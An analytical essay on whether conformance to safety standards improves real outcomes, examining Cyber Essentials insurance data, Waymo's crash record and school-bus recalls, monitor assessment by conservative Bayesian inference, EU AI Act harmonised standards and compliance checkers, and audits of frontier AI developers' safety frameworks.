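The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which cites insurance data from 2022. In that data, certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In a speech on the day of publication, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the figure at 92 percent and said the government "can now prove" that the scheme works.

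The figures do not prove that. Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in insurance cover, but not in how careful the organisations are. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that fewer than 1 percent of eligible organisations held a certificate, about 31,000 out of more than five million. A group that small could easily be unusual. Certified organisations told the evaluators that they would very probably have adopted the protections anyway, and the evaluators acknowledged that such organisations may already be more inclined towards security.

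An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose uncertified organisations make ten claims per thousand policies and certified ones make two, which is 80 percent fewer. If the certified organisations would have made four without the scheme, certification reduced their claims by 50 percent, a large benefit but much smaller than the 80 percent difference between the groups.

Other evidence makes some benefit likely. In a 2015 laboratory study cited by DSIT, the protections dealt with 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach over the internet, compared with none when the protections were absent. Self-selection cannot explain a laboratory result, but real organisations may not maintain the protections as well as the researchers did.

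In the survey, 35 percent of certified organisations first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required it. These organisations had less choice, so comparing their claims before and after certification would be a better test of the scheme than making the same comparison for volunteers. They would still differ from companies that never sought government work.

Among 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, 42 percent said they met only some of the five protections. ISO 27001 is a broader standard for managing information security. A company can evidently conform to such a standard and still lack basic safeguards, the weakness that Fenton and Neil saw in standards that concentrate on process.

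### What could carry over to software

The OHSAS results are good evidence that requirements about process can affect outcomes. They do not show that DO-178C or IEC 61508 has such an effect, and a 20 percent reduction would be far too small to justify a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Airliner software is also harder to study, because its dangerous failures are too rare to count and there are few uncertified systems to compare it with, whereas injuries and insurance claims are common and many organisations have no OHSAS certificate.

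Medical devices may come closer. According to the National Research Council, larger manufacturers in 2007 often chose to follow a standard such as IEC 61508, while US regulators imposed no uniform one. Regulators attributed 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software, several times the 68 events in the calculation above. Researchers could match manufacturers that adopted a standard with similar ones that did not, and compare their software recalls per device in use before and after adoption. They could also separately analyze changes to existing software, which introduced the defects behind 192 of the 242 recalls.

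Reporting would be the main difficulty. In a 1986 US government study of more than 1,000 device failures, only 1 percent had been reported to the regulator. If a standard made manufacturers better at noticing and reporting faults, those that conformed might have more recalls on record even though their devices were safer.

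## Driverless cars: field data without an established standard

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Its cars have had enough crashes to compare with those of human drivers, but the standards that deal with this kind of software are only a few years old. Aviation, by contrast, has a mature software standard but too few failures to test it.

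### Software that nobody specified in full

A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, predict where they will go and choose a path around them. Developers build much of the software for this with machine learning. They collect examples, such as camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and run a training program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the examples.

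Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels represent a pedestrian. An engineer can trace the requirement "detect pedestrians" to a network and a set of tests, but not to the numbers that make the network detect one child and miss another. Test coverage is also less informative, because a network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image. Testing a single image may execute almost every line of code and still show very little about what the network has learned.

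The requirements for the whole car are incomplete too. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across a street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact. The child had minor injuries. A speed limit does not specify how slowly a car should pass such a scene, and a car that passes too fast may have no broken part or coding error.

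### Four standards for automated driving

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe four standards that developers can use together.

| Standard | Main concern | What it asks of developers | What an assessor mainly judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Hazard ratings, software safety requirements, and tests of each unit and of the combined software | The process, with some product evidence |
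| ISO 21448 | Functions that are inadequate although nothing has failed | Design measures, testing and activities during use, within an argument that the risk is not unreasonable | The product in its setting, and the argument |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components based on artificial intelligence | An adaptation of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to such components, with an assurance argument | The argument |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | The autonomous product as a whole | A safety case whose evidence others can scrutinise | The argument |

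ISO 26262 fits driverless cars least well. Under the standard, analysts rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. With nobody driving, they can count only on other road users for that control, by getting out of the way. A developer could also show that the car's computer runs a neural network as intended, even though the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. ISO 21448 covers that kind of mistake, but developers still have to find the situations that cause it.

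Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, thinks the car industry's idea of safety is too weak. ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) takes this to mean "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He argues that acceptable safety requires more than the absence of unreasonable risk, just as food must be more than non-toxic. If he is right, even flawless conformance to ISO 26262 would not establish that a car is acceptably safe.

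In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Koopman proposes treating safety as a set of constraints a system must satisfy, instead of a total risk to reduce. A fleet that injured half as many people as human drivers would, but regularly drove past children boarding school buses, would do well on total risk and still break a constraint. Koopman also questions the usual definition of a safety case, which refers to "a given operating environment", because roads change and nobody can describe them completely.

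As worded, the old definition in ISO 26262 arguably already forbids driving past boarding children, because doing so is an unreasonable risk. But somebody has to identify the behaviour before anyone can judge whether its risk is reasonable, and a list of constraints would at least make developers look for it.

### Audits of the safety case

Before releasing a new version of its software, Waymo uses internal criteria and a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. It later uses crash data to check that decision. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. Remote assistance staff answer queries that a car sends when its software cannot reliably identify what its sensors detect.

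EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD found Waymo's safety framework complied with an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments. This is useful evidence that Waymo builds and reviews its arguments in an orderly way, but weaker evidence for any particular claim in them, because a well-structured argument can still omit a dangerous situation, as the hazard analysis did on the Cambrian line.

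### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own comparison covers Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from crashes reported to the police and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo excludes motorways from this benchmark and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most.

| Outcome of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
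|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exact. The injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32 percent of human injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 696, and the reduction would be smaller but still 74 percent.

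The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A cautious driver can avoid most collisions at intersections but has less control over the car behind.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They began with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates. Because companies had to report trivial contacts that no human driver would, the researchers also read the description of each incident to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars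 had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

Insurance claims are consistent with this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for the general driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared with people driving the latest models, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

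### How far the comparisons can be trusted

All of this work depends on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. The IIHS study also depends on judgement, because companies write the incident descriptions and often leave out details. The federal data record police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes belonged in the count, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate.

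Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found further problems by having a language model classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way because its output tended to follow the company's framing. Using towing as a sign of severity would instead make automated vehicles look worse by overstating the damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was, because companies also tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves.

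Empty cars are a bigger problem for comparisons of injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found injuries in 28 percent of automated vehicles' more severe crashes and in 66 percent of comparable human ones. Counting only occupied automated cars raised their figure to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap. Putting fewer people at risk may benefit the public, but it doesn't show how well the car drives. Empty taxis could also cancel that benefit by adding traffic.

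The usual human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a driverless car could have a lower crash rate and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo uses a model of such a person in its collision tests, but it cannot calculate a matching crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues defend the usual benchmark as a description of how people actually drive, but add that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

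Some outcomes are too rare to judge from the IIHS data. The study counted three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger dataset is more encouraging, with nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected. No driverless car in the study was in a fatal crash, but a fleet as safe as human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the fatal crash rate is below the human one would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that a well-known RAND paper on this problem cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had worked through the same problem for aircraft.

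The results also apply only where Waymo has driven, which analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted is limited to urban roads the company has already mapped. But the different methods all indicate that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human-driven ones on those roads, and none of the objections is large enough to reverse that finding.

### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

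NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains the cause. Waymo designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as an obstruction and moved it to clear the road. As with the Perth accelerometers, a new version had exposed a weakness in an older feature. No part had failed, and Waymo left blank the field on the form for any federal vehicle standard the product had breached.

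Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

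The behaviour continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). TÜV SÜD had already audited the remote assistance programme, and one wrong answer does not discredit that audit. The recall had changed the software, but changing the car's own decisions does not help if the car then follows wrong advice from an assistant.

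Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). Koopman had already observed that the recall had not fully solved the problem (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. It said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported finishing the work (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the cars would have met fewer school buses over the summer, when schools are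 closed for much of the time.

None of these events appears in Waymo's crash rates, because nobody was hit. If one of the cars had seriously injured a pupil, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and its reduction in such crashes would have fallen only from 95 to 93 percent.

In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, argued that people should judge the technology by data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right when the decision is whether to allow driverless taxis at all. Human drivers do not set a good example either, since five of them passed the same Austin bus on 12 January. But a software fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, can appear in 3,000 cars within weeks. A regulator cannot identify which behaviour to correct from the overall crash rate.

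Two later recalls concern other situations. One version of the software could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). It could also enter a closed construction zone on a motorway and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and on motorways while it worked on permanent corrections. Limiting where a system operates is a sensible response to an incomplete specification, but a developer can do this only after someone has found the gap.

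### The Cruise accident

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Pulling out of traffic is usually safer after a collision, but not when someone is under the car. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

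Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. Teoh and colleagues describe the accident as one of two that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down a driverless programme. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian.

Waymo's record cannot be used to defend Cruise, and nobody outside Cruise can calculate its crash rate because the company did not publish the necessary mileage. The IIHS study found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were possibly serious enough to report to the police. In 32 of them, the researchers thought that the Cruise car was not the main contributor. That classification is based on who started the crash, but the worst of Cruise's conduct in this accident came after the first impact.

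### When the data omit the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad studied a related problem mathematically. They imagined a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a driverless car's plan or intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They asked what happens when the records show that it failed but not in which of these two ways.

They used *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. After some period of use, that confidence is

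aG / [aG + (1 − a)B].

Here *a* is the assessor's initial confidence that the monitor meets its design target. *G* is the lowest probability that a monitor meeting the target would have produced the observed record, and *B* is the highest probability that an inadequate monitor would have produced it.

Suppose the record contains one missed danger. If the assessor cannot rule out that a monitor meeting the target would fail only by raising false alarms, *G* is zero, because such a monitor would never miss a danger. Confidence then falls to zero, and no later success can restore it. If the record doesn't specify the type of failure, it could have been a false alarm from that same monitor, so *G* is above zero and confidence can recover. The assessor with less detailed data therefore ends up more confident, even after making the most cautious calculation those data allow.

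The effect is smaller, but still large, if other evidence shows that even good monitors make both kinds of error at some minimum rate. In one example, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. When there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

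Salako and Muhammad use illustrative reliability targets and do not convert the monitor's errors into crashes per mile. Their results also hold only between significant software updates. They cite methods for carrying some confidence over to a new version when there is good reason to think it is at least as safe, so Chambers (2025) goes too far in concluding, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that every changed line of code or network parameter invalidates claims based on safe operating hours. But Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions, and the faulty release of August 2025 was in wide use for only about two months.

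### What US companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold, which brought the reports closer to what human drivers report to the police. As of the July 2026 IIHS study, no national rule required companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving, and to use standard codes for crash types and injuries. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

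The law has gaps beyond data collection. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) summarises an article by Tina Sever and Giuseppe Contissa, who found that most of the US and European rules they examined still assume a human driver. When nobody is driving, it is therefore unclear who has to comply and who is responsible for a failure.

Better crash reports would make comparisons like Waymo's possible for every company, but they would not have revealed the school-bus problem. To find problems like that, a regulator would also need evidence of dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, such as the footage from cameras on Austin's school buses.

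## The EU AI Act: when meeting a standard counts as meeting the law

British safety inspectors use published standards as a benchmark, but they can still find that a company did too little even if it met one. The European Union's AI Act gives standards more legal force. If an AI system conforms to a standard that the European Commission has listed, the authorities must presume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU has regulated products under this rule, called the *presumption of conformity*, since 1985. As *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out, the EU modelled the Act on product safety law rather than on its earlier laws on data and online platforms.

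### From legal requirement to listed standard

Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The presumption comes about in five steps:

1. The Act states what a high-risk system must achieve, mostly without specifying technical methods. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the developer, whom the Act calls the *provider*, to run a quality management system.
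2. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on these subjects. It made its first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
3. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts come from industry, civil society and academia, and join through their national standards bodies. Those bodies comment on each draft and normally vote on the final text.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
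5. The provider applies the standard. Under *Article 40*, the presumption then holds "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption moves the burden of proof onto public authorities. Suppose an authority doubts that recruiters can really overrule a system that screens job applications. Unless the provider has followed a listed standard on human oversight, it has to explain why its arrangements satisfy the Act. If it has followed one, the authority has to show that they do not. The risk to applicants is the same in both cases, because the system and the recruiters are the same.

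Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*. Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through the product's existing assessment, which may involve an outside body. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself if it has fully applied the listed standards, but otherwise it must use an outside body. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, following every recommended method does not reduce the independence required of the assessor.

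### One listed standard and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission's listing of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Several other standards for the Act were still drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 and listed in October |
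| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027 |

The dates for the drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. In September 2026, the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité counted 18 published standards from the committee and 35 under development. The major publications it named include only two full European standards, EN 18286 and one on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

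The EU postponed most obligations for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, partly because standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that late standards, along with late preparations by national authorities, made compliance more burdensome than expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers could always comply without a standard, but lawmakers evidently thought it unreasonable to expect many of them to do so.

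EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, so a provider that follows it perfectly must still show by other means that its system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. Britain's national standards body, BSI, suggested broader coverage in July, before the standard was listed, when it advertised EN 18286 as providing presumption of conformity with the Act. The Act's wording is awkward even for Article 17, because Article 40 attaches the presumption to Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission presumably does not consider this an obstacle, since it listed the standard.

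### What the quality management standard asks for

The Commission wanted a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, has different aims and definitions from the Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the draft standard released for comment in October 2025. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, with a note that these include the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

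Judging by their titles and the definitions, the main clauses would produce the following kinds of evidence. The published version numbers its clauses differently.

| Clause in the draft | What it covers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Which legal requirements apply, and a strategy for meeting them | Process |
| 5. Management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authority | Process |
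| 6. Planning | Risks to the management system, and measurable objectives | Process |
| 7. Support | Resources, competence and communication | Process |
| 8. Product realization | Risk, design, data, verification and validation | Process, with product evidence from any tests |
| 9. Operation and control | Suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents | Process, with field evidence once people use the system |
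| 10. Performance evaluation | Reviews and improvement of the management system | Process |

Similarly, the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation, the life cycle and evidence.

Clause 8 matters most for judging the product. The draft defines *validation* as confirming that the specified requirements are met and are adequate for the system's intended purpose, which is the check the vegetable slicer needed. However, its definition of *verification* allows evidence from tests, inspections, calculations or a review of documents, so the provider chooses how much evidence comes from the product itself. Clause 9 should produce useful field evidence, but only after the provider has begun to sell the system.

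Providers also choose how to meet the Act's other requirements, whether through listed standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or their own technical solutions. In the draft's example, a maker of AI fall detectors develops its own method after a detailed risk assessment.

Suppose two companies sell fall detectors to care homes. One detector misses one fall in 100, and the other misses one in five. Both companies could have a compliance strategy, trained staff, test records and a monitoring plan. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a general quality management standard can hardly define that level for fall detectors, exam marking and power grids alike. Each company is therefore the first to judge whether its own detector is accurate enough.

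A more specific standard could set a testable limit on missed falls. By the formula for failure-free tests, detecting about 300 falls in a row would support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that a detector misses fewer than one in 100. The worse detector would have only about a 1 percent chance of detecting even 20 in a row. Making the test realistic would be hard, because young volunteers falling onto mats may not move like frail residents. But fall detectors, unlike the most critical aircraft software, fail often enough for testers to measure the failure rate, so the impossibility of testing for very rare failures is a weak reason to rely mainly on process evidence for systems like these.

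### Arguments for and against the approach

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues that listed standards create legal certainty, turn regulation into usable engineering practice and support a common European approach. A small company can follow a published procedure instead of paying lawyers to interpret the word "appropriate". The standards bodies can also update technical methods as the field quickly changes, without asking lawmakers to amend the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, and that the standard will strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

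Providers benefit from legal certainty whether or not the standard makes their systems safer. How much the public benefits depends largely on who writes the requirements and whether those requirements work.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". Fusani and Lami had made a similar complaint about software safety committees. The Observatory had asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The department responsible answered that it held no documents showing them, as the Commission confirmed in its reply to the Ombudsman. Without that list, it is hard for outsiders to check the complaint or for the Commission to refute it.

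The Commission supervises the work. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They advise on the law but do not vote or write the text. Before listing a standard, the Commission assesses whether it gives the protection the Act requires, and governments or the European Parliament can object afterwards. But the Commission regards the technical content as the standards bodies' responsibility. Officials can readily check that a standard has a clause for each legal requirement, but until the standard has been used, it is much harder to check whether those clauses prevent harm.

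Rushing standards could make this worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a delayed standard could skip the formal vote if national bodies had approved the draft at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with their comments in the next version. A standard might therefore be published with a dangerous omission that a national body had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. CEN's catalogue lists a formal vote on EN 18286 that closed in June 2026, so that standard apparently did not skip the vote.

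EN 18286 also has almost no record of use, and the obligations it supports do not apply until the end of 2027. Regulators could use the time before then to plan how to test whether the standard works. Because it is voluntary, only some providers will adopt it. If authorities recorded who conformed, how widely each system was used and which serious incidents followed, researchers could compare providers that conformed with those that did not over time, correcting for self-selection as Viswanathan and colleagues did for workplace safety certificates.

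### Online compliance checkers

Providers without legal staff can turn to free online tools that offer to assess their obligations. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, chosen from 45. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as a model's documentation. One of the questionnaires had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

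Tao and colleagues recorded which articles of the Act each tool covered. Ten of the 12 tools covered the rules on prohibited practices and the classification of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the high-risk system itself. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the Commission's own, covered none of those seven articles.

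None of the 12 checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A provider that misunderstands "biometric identification" could therefore get the wrong classification without warning. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited using an older language model and the same system as high-risk using a newer one. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer after the user objected.

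The researchers also completed the eight questionnaires for six imaginary systems and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may". Some of this hedging is justified, because the answer can depend on facts the tool does not have. However, the reports seldom included an explanation of which missing fact would settle the matter.

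Tao and colleagues concluded that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may create a "false sense of compliance". This criticism is partly unfair to tools that promise only to classify a system, and the researchers did not try to establish the correct legal answer in every case. The findings still matter for self-assessment, because a short questionnaire can sort a system into a legal category but does not collect the evidence needed to show that the system is accurate or secure.

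### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate obligations that began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following the code can help a developer demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, only harmonised standards, which are European standards written at its request, give that presumption. Article 40 would allow such standards for general-purpose models too, but those now in preparation concern high-risk systems.

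For models that could cause severe harm across the EU, the code lists capabilities and tendencies to consider in assessing that risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these appear in popular public benchmarks, the question sets developers use to report a model's performance. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 22 categories drawn from the code, allowing more than one category per question.

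| Category in the code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
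| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the large numbers are less reassuring than they look, because most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions. A wrong answer to one of these may show only that the model did not know a fact.

The sorting was reasonably reliable, since the language model mostly agreed with human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Nobody designed MMLU to test whether a model can evade oversight, so the absence of such questions is unsurprising. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, which might have given some evidence of a model's ability to do AI research. The study does show that a developer could publish excellent scores on well-known benchmarks without giving a regulator any evidence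 about some of the most serious risks. It does not show that developers failed to test for those risks, because, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledged, companies also commission more specialised tests, often confidential, from evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

### Audits against a developer's own framework

Several US states instead require developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has required such frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in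 2028.

An auditor with good access could establish, for example, whether the developer ran the promised tests before release, whether it tested the version it later released, and whether the promised safeguards were working. But an auditor may not check even these things. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

The result would still depend on what the developer had promised. Suppose two companies' models each complete 12 of 50 hacking tasks in a test. The first company promised in its framework to apply "appropriate safeguards" if a model poses a serious cyber risk. The second promised to withhold any model that completes more than ten of the tasks. If both release their models with the same safeguards, the second has clearly broken its promise, while the first may well pass its audit. The company with the more precise framework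 gets the worse result, even though the models are equally dangerous.

Audits could therefore encourage developers to write vaguer promises. The second company could also raise its limit to 20 tasks before the next audit. Publishing the framework discourages this somewhat, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions and ask what justified the change.

In Osborne and colleagues' terms, the auditor judges the developer against required practice that the developer itself wrote. Whether those requirements are adequate depends on what would make the model safe, and someone else has to judge that. The auditor could begin by reporting which promises were too vague to test and which limits the developer had relaxed since the previous year.
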